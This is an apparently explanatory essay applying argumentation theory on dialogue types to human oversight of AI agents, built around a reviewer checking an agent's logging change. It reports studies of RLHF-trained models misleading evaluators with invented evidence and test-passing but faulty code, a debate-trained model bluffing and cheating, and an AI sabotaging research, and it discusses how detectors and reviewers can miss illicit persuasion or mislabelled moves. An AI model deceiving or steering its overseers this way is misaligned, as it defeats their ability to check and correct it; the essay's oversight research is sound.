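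In the paper's example, three agents representing a student union, a lecturers' union and the government discuss British tuition fees. In their inquiry, they find that education is over budget, because spending of 13.1 exceeds the expected return of 7 plus acceptable losses of 3. The system recommends raising fees when national economic security is ranked as the highest value. A user can then rerank the values, which may change the recommendation but not the facts.

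This keeps preferences from influencing the facts, and the reviewer needs that too. However, the government agent, which had also started the dialogue, supplied all three budget figures. The others accepted them because the system assumes that its agents are honest. The agent that wrote the payment change would likewise supply most of the facts about it, so the reviewer needs some facts from another source, even if the inquiry comes first.

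Riley and colleagues leave the standard of proof to whoever uses the system. They suggest that in a safety-critical application, a single argument might be enough to accept a safety-critical statement, while a majority vote could be enough elsewhere. When agents had arguments for both a statement and its negation, their own program, which they had limited time to build, accepted the positive statement. It would therefore accept a warning worded as "the log exposes data" but ignore the same warning worded as "the log is not safe".

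### How sure the reviewer needs to be

A better standard depends on the costs of being wrong. Suppose that approving a change that leaks data costs 100, and needlessly delaying a safe one costs 5. The units could be thousands of dollars. If p is the probability that the change is safe, then:

expected cost of approving = 100 × (1 − p)

expected cost of delaying = 5 × p

Approving is cheaper when 100 × (1 − p) < 5 × p, which means that p must exceed 100/105, or about 95%.

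This helps to explain Walton's remark that deliberators should choose the best proposal even if it is only marginally better. At p = 96%, approving has an expected cost of 4 and delaying has an expected cost of 4.8, so approval is only slightly better even though the reviewer is almost certain that the change is safe. A slight advantage is enough to choose between actions, but the facts behind the comparison may still need strong evidence.

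The calculation also shows when a check is worth running. A reviewer who is 90% sure that the change is safe should delay, at an expected cost of 4.5. Suppose a test would catch 80% of leaks and never raise a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the change is safe rises to 0.90/0.92, or 97.8%, and the reviewer can approve. The remaining risk is the 2% chance that there is a leak and the test misses it, so the expected cost falls to 2. The test is worth running if it costs less than the difference, 2.5, even if it doesn't settle the question permanently, as a strict inquiry would have to.

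A new proposal can raise the standard for approval without any new evidence. Suppose a colleague suggests releasing the change but withholding the support firm's access to the log, which would mean a loss of 2 whether or not the log is safe. Full approval now has to beat this option too, so p must exceed 98%. Even a clean result from the test would leave p just short of that. A reviewer who considers only "approve" and "delay" may therefore take a risk that a third option would have made unnecessary.

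The harms in a real case are harder to estimate. Walton and colleagues present their model of deliberation as an alternative to cost-benefit analysis, and Hitchcock and colleagues chose not to assume that participants can score every outcome on a single scale. But rough figures can still be useful, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the harms. If a leak is between 10 and 40 times as bad as a delay, the threshold is between about 91% and 98%.

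### How people deliberate

Doctors and patients often have to act on incomplete evidence. Walton reprints part of a hemophilia consultation that Lamiani and colleagues studied. A patient with hepatitis has refused treatment because he feels well and has always avoided drugs. The doctor tells him that the treatment has an 80% chance of success and warns that the virus can become active again after 30 years. The patient agrees only after the doctor promises that they can stop the treatment if the side effects are too severe.

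That promise made a wrong decision less harmful, which lowers the certainty a person needs before going ahead, even though it did not make the treatment more likely to work. A software team can do the same by releasing a change that it can quickly undo. Undoing the change can fix a broken payment page, but it doesn't help if outsiders have already copied customer data.

Lamiani and colleagues treat the conversation as a deliberation, although the doctor recommends the treatment almost at once and then defends it. By Atkinson and colleagues' criteria, the conversation looks at least partly like persuasion. Lamiani and colleagues also found that the topic could shift as new problems arose, so one visit contained several deliberations. When a review similarly moves from privacy to release dates, somebody has to keep track of the questions still open.

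Felton and Crowell (2022), in *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise*, compared persuasion with deliberation in an experiment. They formed 157 pairs of people who disagreed about capital punishment and randomly assigned each pair either to persuade each other or to seek consensus in an online chat. The participants were 162 novices, all first-year college students, and 152 experienced arguers, who were law students and doctoral candidates in science.

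Pairs seeking consensus more often reviewed their progress and accepted, rejected or qualified positions. Novices trying to persuade introduced new claims more often than any other group, sometimes instead of answering their partner. Experienced arguers more often asked their partner to elaborate, established what their partner was committed to and restated their partner's argument, whether they had been told to persuade or to seek consensus. These habits would also be useful for questioning an AI.

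Whether consensus-seeking leads to better answers is less clear. Felton and Crowell counted types of moves and could not check the pairs' conclusions, because a question like capital punishment has no agreed answer. The pairs also started with opposing views and had no power to change the law, so by Walton's standard none of them were deliberating. Earlier studies that Felton and Crowell cite had mixed results. In one, young people who sought consensus were more likely to revise their arguments in response to criticism. In another, undergraduates showed more critical reasoning when they tried to persuade. A third found that aiming for agreement can lead people to accept ideas without examining them. The AI consultants that gave up right answers in Disagreement Resolution had a similar weakness.

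### Deploying an AI on the strength of debate

AI companies face a larger version of the reviewer's decision when they consider deploying a new system. One way to support such a decision is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the AI through debate to make it honest. The case rests on four claims:

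1. The AI has become good at debate.
2. Being good at debate implies that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest during deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The fourth claim depends on the stakes, so the company can make it true by choosing what work to give the AI. If the AI does only work in which a single false result causes little damage, the company can accept more doubt about the AI's honesty. A mostly honest AI is not good enough for work in which one false result could be disastrous.

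Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument is "not strong with current techniques". The second claim looks especially difficult. Bob bluffed in Kenton and colleagues' debate training, which shows that an AI can become better at winning debates without becoming more honest.

A safety case also starts from the conclusion it has to support, so it is closer to persuasion than to deliberation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on alignment safety cases for departing from the practice of safety-critical industries. It argues that a safety case should help developers reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas AI researchers have mostly used it to justify a finished system at deployment. By then, the developer has a preferred answer, and revising the system is expensive.

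### Urgency and preferred outcomes

Urgency can be a good reason to accept more risk. If the shop's biggest sale starts tomorrow and a delay would cost 20 instead of 5, the threshold for approval falls from 95% to 100/120, or about 83%. But the deadline does not make the log any safer, so a reviewer who was 80% sure before hearing about the sale should still be 80% sure afterwards and should not approve the change. If the reviewer had no time to check whether refunds reach the log, they should record that question as open.

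An agent that wants approval can lower the threshold by exaggerating the harm from delay, without making any claim about the log. The reviewer would do better to get that estimate from someone else, such as the head of customer support. It also helps to write down the estimates of harm before seeing the results of any checks, because a reviewer who wants to approve the change could otherwise adjust the estimates until approval looks justified.

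Atkinson and colleagues observe that participants in a deliberation can forget that nobody owns the options and start championing one. They see little harm in this by itself, since a champion leaves the decision to the others. But they note that a shift to persuasion can turn a casual remark into a firm commitment. For example, the reviewer might say early in the discussion, "It would be good if support staff could see failed payments today." The agent could later treat this as a requirement and reject every plan that involves waiting. The reviewer can reply that it was only one consideration, and that nobody has yet shown the log to be safe.

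## When a change of dialogue type helps and when it misleads

The conversation about the payment change included several kinds of dialogue. The reviewer asked what the log records, challenged the answer, and then had to decide what to release. Argumentation theorists call such changes dialectical shifts and don't treat them as faults in themselves, since people deliberate poorly if they never pause to settle a question of fact.

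Shifts can be sudden or gradual. In a sudden shift, as Walton and Macagno describe it, people close one dialogue and open an unrelated one. Two negotiators might finish their talks, meet in a bar and start arguing about soccer. In a gradual shift, the new dialogue grows out of the old one. People deciding whether to build a nuclear reactor may begin to question an expert about whether reactors are safe. A gradual shift is easier to miss because the topic stays the same.

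### The test for a legitimate shift

A shift is an embedding if the second dialogue serves the goal of the first. In an example that Walton and Macagno discuss, a homeowner has signed a fixed-price contract that requires concrete foundations but doesn't say how deep. The contractor suggests two feet, while the owner thinks five is more usual. The contractor points out that he gave way over steel girders for the roof, so now it is the owner's turn. The owner instead asks what the government specifies for this soil, how deep the foundations of nearby buildings are, and how high the earthquake risk is. The negotiation pauses for this information-seeking dialogue and resumes once they know how deep the foundations need to be.

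Krabbe and van Laar (2007), in *About Old and New Dialectic*, reconstruct Walton's test for such cases. A shift is legitimate if it meets three conditions:

1. The second dialogue helps to achieve the goal of the first.
2. The speaker has made it clear that the type of dialogue has changed.
3. The other party agrees, openly or tacitly.

The owner's questions meet the first two conditions, and the third if the contractor is willing to look up the standards. Harmless interruptions are exempt as long as the dialogue can resume. Walton and Macagno also allow both parties to drop the original goal and agree on a new one, as the negotiators in the bar did.

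*Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory* (Macagno, 2008) describes a shift from negotiation to quarrel. An airline's new chief executive cut costs, and the angry union began to portray him as a devil. The talks broke down and the company went bankrupt. The company may have had other problems, but the insults clearly did nothing to bring a deal closer. The shift therefore fails the first condition, however openly the union made it.

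Walton observes that a discussion can decay in stages, first into negotiation and then into a quarrel. A personal attack often starts this decline because it tempts the other side to reply with another. In a Canadian parliamentary debate in 1989, the leader of the opposition asked why the finance minister didn't apply his new sales tax to his party's election lies. The minister replied that he had heard abuse but no question, and that if they were going to debate the tax, they should debate it. A reviewer can likewise point out the shift and return to the original question.

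### The same argument in the wrong dialogue

Walton uses shifts between types of dialogue to explain why some bad arguments are convincing. His definition of a fallacy, which Krabbe and van Laar quote, is an argument that seems correct but falls short of a standard of correctness in its context and seriously obstructs the goal of the dialogue. One reason it can seem correct is that the same argument would be correct in another type of dialogue.

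Walton and Macagno give the example of a union leader who argues for a pay raise and adds that angry workers may strike, with disastrous consequences for everyone. The president of the board replies that he would gladly agree, but his colleagues would rather close the shop. Both remarks would be useful in wage bargaining, where each side needs to know what the other will do without a deal, but they don't help to determine whether the workers deserve a raise.

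This example also shows a weakness in the test. The president seems to accept the new dialogue by replying with his own threat, so the shift could count as an agreed change of goal, but Walton and Macagno still call it a fallacy. A reply like his is weak evidence of agreement, because people can respond to a new kind of dialogue without noticing that it has replaced the old one. Oversight would be safer if it required the judge to agree explicitly to a shift.

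The second example is an attack on a speaker's bias. Wilma argues that reports exaggerate the problem of acid rain and that action would cost too much. Her opponent replies that she is a director of a coal company, so nobody should take her argument at face value. If people were relying on Wilma's word as an expert, this would be a good answer to Walton's critical question about trustworthiness. In a persuasion dialogue, however, she has offered arguments that others can examine, and her directorship does not change what action would cost. Macagno grants that the attack rests on a reasonable principle, because someone defending her own interests may not be trying to clarify the issue. But he considers it fallacious here because it presents further discussion as impossible without showing that Wilma is wrong.

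A reviewer could dismiss the agent in the same way by saying, "You would say that, because your training rewarded you for getting changes approved." That incentive is a good reason to look for other evidence if the agent has merely asserted that the log is safe, but if it has pointed to a line in the settings file, the reviewer should read that line.

### How mathematicians change dialogue type

Mathematicians routinely change the type of dialogue, usually without misleading anyone. Aberdein (2020), in *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice*, draws on Krabbe's list of settings in which proofs occur. Mathematicians who look for a proof together are conducting an inquiry. Presenting a proof to the others in the group is persuasion embedded in that inquiry. Publishing it in a journal is persuasion aimed at other mathematicians, and teaching it combines information-seeking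 with persuasion. Aberdein notes that progress is seldom this smooth, because a failed attempt at verification sends everyone back to inquiry.

These shifts pass the test. Trying to persuade colleagues serves the inquiry because they may find an error the author missed, and anyone who submits a paper to a journal knows that referees will look for faults.

An argument can succeed in one type of dialogue and fail in another. Aberdein, in *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof*, cites Andrew Wiles's first attempt to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which convinced its initial audience but not the referees. Alfred Kempe's supposed proof, published in 1879, that four colors are enough for any map received far less scrutiny than Wiles's, and mathematicians widely accepted it for eleven years before someone found a flaw. Aberdein concludes that a proof has to succeed in both inquiry and persuasion.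 Success in teaching is desirable but neither necessary nor sufficient, since some arguments that help students would not convince an expert.

An AI's explanation can skip the persuasion stage. The agent may explain the payment change as clearly as a good lecturer explains a theorem. But other mathematicians have usually tried to find fault with the theorem before the lecture, and perhaps nobody has done the same with the agent's claim about the log.

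One remedy is to label claims by how thoroughly they have been checked. The mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn welcomed publishing speculative work, but wanted authors to mark it so that nobody would mistake a conjecture for a theorem. Aberdein interprets their proposal as a way to prevent illicit shifts. The agent could likewise mark which of its statements about the log it has tested and which it has only inferred.

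### The prover and the skeptic

The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes understands deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic. In Aberdein's summary, the prover presents a proof and the skeptic asks searching but fair questions. Their exchanges either improve the proof until mathematicians generally accept it or show that it is unsound. The skeptic can be a coauthor before publication, a journal referee, or a reader years later.

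The dialogue is adversarial because the skeptic has to challenge the proof. Mathematicians' agreement is worth little if nobody has tried hard enough to find a mistake. The dialogue is also cooperative because the challenges help the prover repair the proof. The skeptic is a better model for a critic of the payment change than a debater who wants to win.

A fair skeptic and a debater respond differently when the prover gives a good answer. If Alice proves that refunds cannot reach the log, the skeptic accepts this and moves on to the next step. In a debate, Bob gains nothing by accepting it, which is why Kenton and colleagues could not get him to confirm correct solutions just by instructing him to. Training a skeptic would mean rewarding a critic for accepting good steps as well as exposing bad ones, which is difficult when nobody knows which steps are good.

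### Four shifts that matter in AI oversight

Each line of dialogue below comes from an AI that is supposed to be helping with the payment change:

| Shift | What the AI says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation becomes advocacy | Asked what the log records: "Only order numbers, which makes this the safest design you could ask for." | Illicit. The reviewer asked for a fact and also got an unannounced argument for approval. |
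| Joint inquiry becomes defense of a position | "I have already ruled out refunds, so it is up to you to prove me wrong." | Illicit. Investigators share the burden of proof, and this places it on one of them. |
| Fact-checking becomes bargaining over approval | "I will remove the time stamps if you stop asking about refunds." | Illicit. No concession can change whether refunds reach the log. |
| Criticism becomes point-scoring | "Alice misspelled two file names, so her whole analysis is worthless." | Illicit. It makes Alice look bad without showing an error in her conclusion. |

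All four have legitimate counterparts. The agent may argue for its change if it says so and the reviewer wants to hear the argument. An investigator who thinks refunds are harmless can present the reasoning and ask the others to find a mistake, as mathematicians do. Once the facts are settled, the reviewer and the agent can negotiate about extra features, as the homeowner could negotiate about everything except whether the house would stand. Bob can mention the misspelled file names if he also shows that the misspellings led Alice to examine the wrong file.

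Bargaining over approval would remain illicit even if the reviewer accepted the offer. Two people negotiating for themselves can agree on a new goal, but the reviewer is checking the log on behalf of customers who have not agreed to one.

Whether a shift is legitimate also depends on which dialogue sets the standard. Walton judges an argument by the type of dialogue in which the participants began. Krabbe and van Laar object that evaluators may choose whichever model suits their research, so the same shift can be illicit by the standards of negotiation and legitimate by those of persuasion. That freedom is reasonable for a scholar analyzing a transcript, but in oversight it would let a developer excuse the agent afterwards by saying the conversation had been persuasion all along. The reviewer can prevent this by writing down the purpose of the conversation before it starts.

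### Evidence that explanation becomes advocacy

Training can turn explanation into advocacy before a conversation begins. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. Michael and colleagues warned that this kind of training could teach a model merely to sound truthful.

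*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect on models that are small by today's standards. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Human evaluators had only three minutes to check the answer against the text. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The model was rewarded when its program passed two easy tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

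Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved more of their answers. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on general chat ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
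| Questions, with a reward based on ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and people found the invented evidence more convincing. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but it was easier to read and its faults were easier to find.

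The question-answering model had first learned to imitate arguments from Michael and colleagues' 2023 debate study, so it was never a neutral explainer. The experiment therefore measured whether the model's advocacy became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll cast serious doubt on the main result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward model had scored arguments without seeing the text. The model in training saw only a short extract, which in 86 to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It could hardly learn to answer correctly, so training could teach it little beyond how to sound convincing.

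Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on chat ratings with a newer model and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The original effect was therefore fragile, but they did not rerun the other two versions or repeat the human evaluations.

The original paper's first author defended withholding the text from the reward model on the grounds that human judges in an earlier debate experiment could not read it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information to help them. In scalable oversight, it is realistic for a judge to be unable to check an answer, but much less realistic for the model to be unable to find the answer itself, since oversight is hardest when the AI knows more than the judge.

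Kenton and colleagues' debate training comes closer to that situation. Alice could solve most of the problems, so ignorance does not explain why she learned to cheat when she had no opponent. The judge was an AI, so the result may not carry over to people. But it supports the point, which Chandna and colleagues accept, that rewarding a model for approval gives it an incentive to mislead. How strongly the model responds to that incentive presumably depends on how much more reward it gets for a true answer than for a false but convincing one.

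### Whether a shift needs an intention

Wen and colleagues call the effect they studied "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it, which leaves open whether the model intended anything. Argumentation theorists often write as though a shift must be intended to be illicit. Macagno describes illicit shifts as manipulation of the dialogue's purpose, and Walton and Macagno consider a slide into quarreling deceptive only if one party wanted the talks to fail, and otherwise useless.

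Krabbe and van Laar's three conditions do not include intent, so a reviewer can establish that a new dialogue does not serve the original goal, that nobody announced it and that nobody agreed to it, without knowing why the shift happened. Walton's verdict on the tax-return question likewise depends on the record of the dialogue, not on anyone's state of mind. An accidental shift can therefore be illicit.

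The participants' aims partly define each type of dialogue, and for an AI, what its training rewarded can serve as a rough substitute for an aim. Similarly, in Macagno's example of biased news, a report that supports one side of a controversy and leaves out the other is persuasion presented as information-seeking. A reader can recognize this without knowing whether the editor planned it. If training has made a model persuasive in this way, its conversation with the reviewer may never change type, because the reviewer is seeking information and the model is persuading from the first sentence. Training is only a rough guide, though, because a model rewarded for approval may still explain things honestly when the truth is convincing.

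Intention matters more when choosing a remedy. If the agent has drifted into advocacy without hiding anything, the reviewer may be able to correct this by asking for the best evidence against its answer, but an agent that is deliberately hiding a leak could respond with a harmless objection. Tools that detect one kind of misleading behavior may miss the other. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on their own models, perhaps because those models could not tell that their programs were wrong and so were not concealing anything.

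## How a change of dialogue type could be detected

A reviewer who suspects that the agent has stopped explaining the payment change and started arguing for it has only the transcript to go on. The transcript shows what each party said and in what order. It does not show what either was trying to achieve, so every sign of a shift also has an innocent explanation:

| Sign | Shift it may point to | Innocent explanation |
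|---|---|---|
| The agent starts making conditional offers | Fact-checking to bargaining | It can trace refunds only if the reviewer gives it access |
| The agent starts asking the questions | Explanation to advocacy, through leading questions | It needs to know which systems the support firm uses |
| A request for evidence gets a new claim instead of an answer | Criticism to point-scoring | The agent gave the evidence earlier |
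| The agent stops conceding or retracting anything | Joint inquiry to defense of a position | Nobody has found a mistake |
| Every fact the agent mentions favors approval | Explanation to advocacy | The facts do favor approval |
| The agent asks the reviewer to disprove its claim | Joint inquiry to defense of a position | The reviewer has made a claim too, and owes support for it |

A shift in the burden of proof is the easiest of these to spot. Koszowy and Walton (2017), in *Profiles of Dialogue for Repairing Faults in Arguments from Expert Opinion*, credit Krabbe with a three-move example in which one party asserts something, the other asks why, and the first asks why not. If the agent answers "Why is the log safe?" with "Why wouldn't it be?", it is asking the questioner to disprove a claim that the agent should prove.

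Who asks the questions is less informative, because questions can be used to persuade. Macagno and Bigi (2017), in *Analyzing the pragmatic structure of dialogues*, labeled the moves in part of a cross-examination from the O. J. Simpson murder trial. Simpson's lawyer first got a detective to confirm that he had mentioned possible suspects, then asked whether any intelligent officer should consider such a person potentially armed and dangerous. The lawyer used questions that established facts to prepare for questions that sought agreement with the lawyer's version of events. An agent could do the same by asking a reviewer whether support staff need to see failed payments, and then whether the reviewer agrees that the staff need the log today.

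Counting objections doesn't help much either. In Felton and Crowell's experiment, criticizing the partner's argument was the most common move whether people were trying to persuade or to reach consensus. Concessions also occurred in good persuasion, as when an experienced arguer revised her arguments twice in one chat in response to valid points. A better sign is the novice persuaders' habit of piling up new claims, which Felton and Crowell compare to a quarrel.

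The mix of moves also changes during an ordinary argument. *SAD* (2026), which presents a large dataset of argumentative dialogues, found that causal reasoning and examples build up steadily in the middle, while at the end speakers draw together points they have already made. A detector that compared the end of a conversation with its beginning could mistake this for a change of dialogue type.

One-sided selection of evidence is the hardest sign to see, because whatever the agent leaves out is missing from the transcript too.

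### Labeling moves instead of conversations

Macagno and Bigi object that the typology describes the purpose of a whole dialogue, but speakers pursue several smaller goals along the way, sometimes within one turn. They therefore label each dialogue move, a stretch of talk with a single purpose, which can be shorter than a turn or span several.

One of their examples is a nine-turn conversation between a doctor and a patient with diabetes. The doctor asks how much water the patient drinks, recommends at least two liters a day and explains that this helps the kidneys. The patient mentions drinking cola instead of wine, the doctor asks about the cola, and the conversation ends with a recommendation and a reason for it. The labels change five times, between sharing information, deliberating and persuading. A detector that flagged every change would have raised five alarms, even though the conversation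 stayed on the patient's drinking habits.

A detector therefore has to separate useful changes from what Macagno and Bigi call dialogue breaks, where a new move does not connect with the previous one. They check four things for continuity: the topic, the content, the kind of response (a question calls for an answer or a refusal) and the conclusion the speaker is working towards. In another consultation, the doctor wants to go through test results, but the patient asks why he has lost his appetite. The doctor says "Really?" and soon tells him to take off his shoes. This is a break, but the patient was probably just worried.

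An illicit shift can be less abrupt than that. When the agent says that the log records "only order numbers, which makes this the safest design you could ask for", the topic, the content and the kind of response all fit the reviewer's question. Only the conclusion doesn't fit, and it is the hardest of the four to identify from the wording.

### Profiles of dialogue

Someone who knows which type of dialogue should be taking place can compare the transcript with what that type allows. A profile of dialogue is a graph of a short sequence of moves, with arrows from each move to the next. In Koszowy and Walton's version of the method, an analyst draws a descriptive profile of what the participants did and a normative profile of what they were allowed to do, then locates the fault where the two differ.

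Koszowy and Walton apply this to appeals to expertise that close off questioning. Suppose the reviewer asks why the log is safe, and the agent replies that a specialist security model has approved it. The reviewer then asks what evidence the approval rests on. Up to this point, the exchange matches the normative profile, which now has two branches. Either the agent supplies the evidence and its argument stands, or it fails to and the argument falls. But suppose the agent instead says that the reviewer is not a security expert and could not understand the evidence. Koszowy and Walton call this kind of move a blocker. It belongs to neither branch, and if the reviewer gives in, the claim stands without any evidence.

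Their real case comes from a patent dispute in which a lawyer questioned the other side's expert, who held more than 100 patents. An engineer working with the lawyer had calculated that a circuit in one of the patents the expert relied on could not work, because its voltages canceled out. The expert demanded to know how the lawyer dared to question his expertise, saying he had been designing circuits since before the lawyer was born. The lawyer politely conceded his expertise and asked him to explain how the circuit worked. After two hours the expert admitted that it didn't, though he blamed the attorneys for the report. The profile therefore also suggests a repair, which is to concede the expertise and repeat the question.

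The method has limits. Koszowy and Walton acknowledge that appeals to expertise can also go wrong when the listener accepts a weak one without asking any questions. The transcript then contains no blocker, because there was no question to block. The method would also miss an agent that politely supplied invented evidence, since the agent would stay on a permitted branch. The comparison also depends on the analyst first choosing the right type of dialogue.

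### How reliably people classify dialogue

A detector would be of little use if trained people could not agree on what a move is for. Several studies have measured this agreement. Macagno and Bigi (2020), in *Analyzing dialogue moves in chronic care communication*, analyzed 40 diabetes consultations using seven categories: three kinds of information-sharing, two kinds of proposal, persuasion and "other". Rapanta and Christodoulou (2019), in *Walton's types of argumentation dialogues as classroom discourse sequences*, divided 20 secondary-school lessons into 570 sequences and sorted them by type.

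The table gives raw agreement where the studies report it, and a coefficient (Krippendorff's alpha or Cohen's kappa) that corrects for agreement by chance. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Study | What two people labeled independently | Raw agreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macagno and Bigi, trial run | Moves in about 30% of the consultations | – | 0.75 |
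| Macagno and Bigi, full study | Moves in all 40 consultations | 90.3% | 0.884 |
| Rapanta and Christodoulou | Sequences in 20% of the lessons | 83.4% | 0.796 |
| Felton and Crowell | Moves in 12% of the chats | – | 0.87 |

These are good results, but in every case at least one of the two people had helped design the categories, so outsiders might agree less.

The averages also don't show that people had the most trouble recognizing persuasion, the kind of move a reviewer would most want to catch. In the diabetes consultations, agreement on persuasion was only 68.6%, while every other category reached at least 82.5%. Persuasion was also the rarest category, at 4.4% of moves.

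A change of dialogue type can be difficult to detect because the same answer can both explain and defend an action, as Walton (2013) points out in a commentary on an earlier study of dialogue types. If you say you were late for work because a power cut stopped your alarm clock, you both explain and excuse your lateness. The agent's account of why it chose order numbers can likewise both explain and defend that choice.

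Rapanta and Christodoulou also found sequences in which someone started a type of dialogue that nobody carried through. These "affordances" made up 10% of the total. A teacher might invite the class to compare two theories and then move on, or a student might raise a new problem that the teacher ignored. Similarly, a reviewer might ask what could go wrong with refunds, and the agent might return to order numbers. Someone looking only for completed changes of type would miss this, although a refusal to change type can be as revealing as a change.

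Another approach is to ask the participants. In *Dialogue types*, Cionea, Hample and Fink (2013) developed questionnaires for persuasion, negotiation, information-seeking and quarreling. *Dialogue Types And Argumentative Behaviors* (2014) extended them to inquiry, deliberation and a new type, information-giving. Respondents rated statements such as "I try to make a deal with the other person" from 0 to 100. The study concluded that the scales were reliable, meaning that the answers within each scale were consistent with one another. This does not show that two observers would classify a conversation in the same way.

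The questionnaires asked how people generally argue, so they can't show when a particular conversation changed type. The 286 students in the second part of the 2014 study preferred persuasion, with an average of 82. Strong correlations between some of the scales had already raised doubts about whether people can tell the types apart in everyday arguments. The study left shifts during a conversation to future research. A reviewer could usefully stop halfway through a conversation and ask what each party thinks it is for.

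### Automatic methods

Nobody appears to have built a system that detects shifts between Walton and Krabbe's types of dialogue, though existing systems do parts of this task. The idea goes back at least to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021), which proposed using the intended type of dialogue to find fallacies. Its example is a debater who makes an emotional appeal that would suit a charity asking for donations but turns the debate into a negotiation.

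Some methods label the moves in a dialogue. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, a language model reads each sentence along with the two preceding turns and assigns one of six labels: claim, claim with reasons, request for reasons, neutral question, concession or retraction. It is useful to separate requests for reasons, which belong to persuasion, from neutral questions, which belong to information-seeking. But the labels describe moves within persuasion, so an offer to remove the time stamps if the reviewer stops asking about refunds would have to go under one of the six, and the record would not show that any bargaining took place.

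Training data can have the same problem. *DICE-BENCH* (2025), a test of how well models use tools in group conversations, treats persuasion, deliberation and negotiation as a single type. A detector trained on its labels could not detect a shift from one to another.

Other systems look for manipulation, which overlaps with illicit shifts but is not the same thing. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) tested four ways of prompting language models to name the manipulation methods in a dataset called MentalManip. The best results for four of the methods were poor:

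| Method | Share of the model's labels that were correct | Share of cases it found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 19% | 14% | 0.16 |
| Rationalization | 26% | 9% | 0.14 |
| Denial | 23% | 10% | 0.13 |
| Feigning innocence | 11% | 4% | 0.05 |

F1 combines the two percentages into one score between 0 and 1. Newer models may do better, but evasion and rationalization are close to what a reviewer would need to catch.

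Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as correct. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) collected 401 examples of manipulative or harmful AI output, which expert annotators labelled with a kappa of 0.68. Its seven categories are kinds of harm, such as economic or emotional, so they would not identify a change of dialogue type. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a classifier that warns people about manipulation while they talk to an AI. The researchers scripted when the AI should manipulate, but human coders found the intended tactic in only 88% of those turns and found manipulation in 2% of the turns meant to be neutral. The study therefore treats a mismatch between the classifier and the script as a disagreement, not necessarily a mistake by the classifier.

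A detector could also use a model's internal activity. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) uses linear probes, simple classifiers trained on that activity, to track persuasion through a conversation. Some of its conversations are artificial, however. In one, the model playing a member of a homeowners' board is instructed to accept the proposal clearly on the third exchange, but successful persuasion is rarely that obvious in real conversations.

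### Building detection into the protocol

A team that designs the conversation doesn't have to guess its type afterwards. Researchers on formal dialogue have long proposed a "control layer", described in the survey *Computational Argumentation-based Chatbots* (2024), which governs how participants choose a dialogue and move from one to another. For the payment change, it could work like this:

1. The reviewer declares the type and the question at the opening: "Information-seeking: what does the log record?"
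2. The agent labels each of its moves as an answer, evidence, an argument, a proposal or an offer.
3. The software keeps a public record of what each party has committed itself to, including retractions. (Formal dialogue games have exact rules for this.)
4. If a move does not belong to the declared type, the software holds it back until the reviewer consents to a shift.

The agent would have to split its remark about "the safest design you could ask for" into an answer and an argument. The reviewer would receive the answer and could decide whether to hear the argument. This also works against a model that persuades from its first sentence, because the model's moves don't match the declaration even if the conversation never changes type.

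The agent could mislabel an argument as an answer, but the reviewer would only have to check whether one label fits one sentence, which is easier than working out the purpose of a whole conversation. Some mislabeling would be unintentional, since trained people often disagreed about persuasion.

Too many requests for consent would be a bigger nuisance. In the conversation about drinking water, the doctor would have needed permission every couple of turns, and a reviewer asked that often would soon start agreeing without reading. It would be better to approve routine shifts in advance, such as the agent giving reasons for a proposal whenever the reviewer asks for them, and to require explicit consent only for bargaining and for any change in the burden of proof.

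Labels do not show what the agent leaves out. The protocol can reduce this problem by requiring the agent, before the dialogue closes, to list every route into the log that it knows about and say which ones it has checked. An agent that knows about refunds must then either mention them or put a false statement on record.

### How often an alert would be right

Illicit shifts are probably rare, and this makes even a good detector's alerts unreliable. Suppose that 2% of turns contain an illicit shift, and that a detector catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other turns. In 10,000 turns:

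| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit shift | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| No illicit shift | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alerts (about 27%) are correct. A conversation of 40 turns would produce about two false alarms on average, and a reviewer might soon ignore all alerts.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more shifts. If the detector caught every shift, 29% of its alerts would be right. If it still caught 90% of shifts but raised false alarms on only 1% of turns without a shift, 65% of its alerts would be right.

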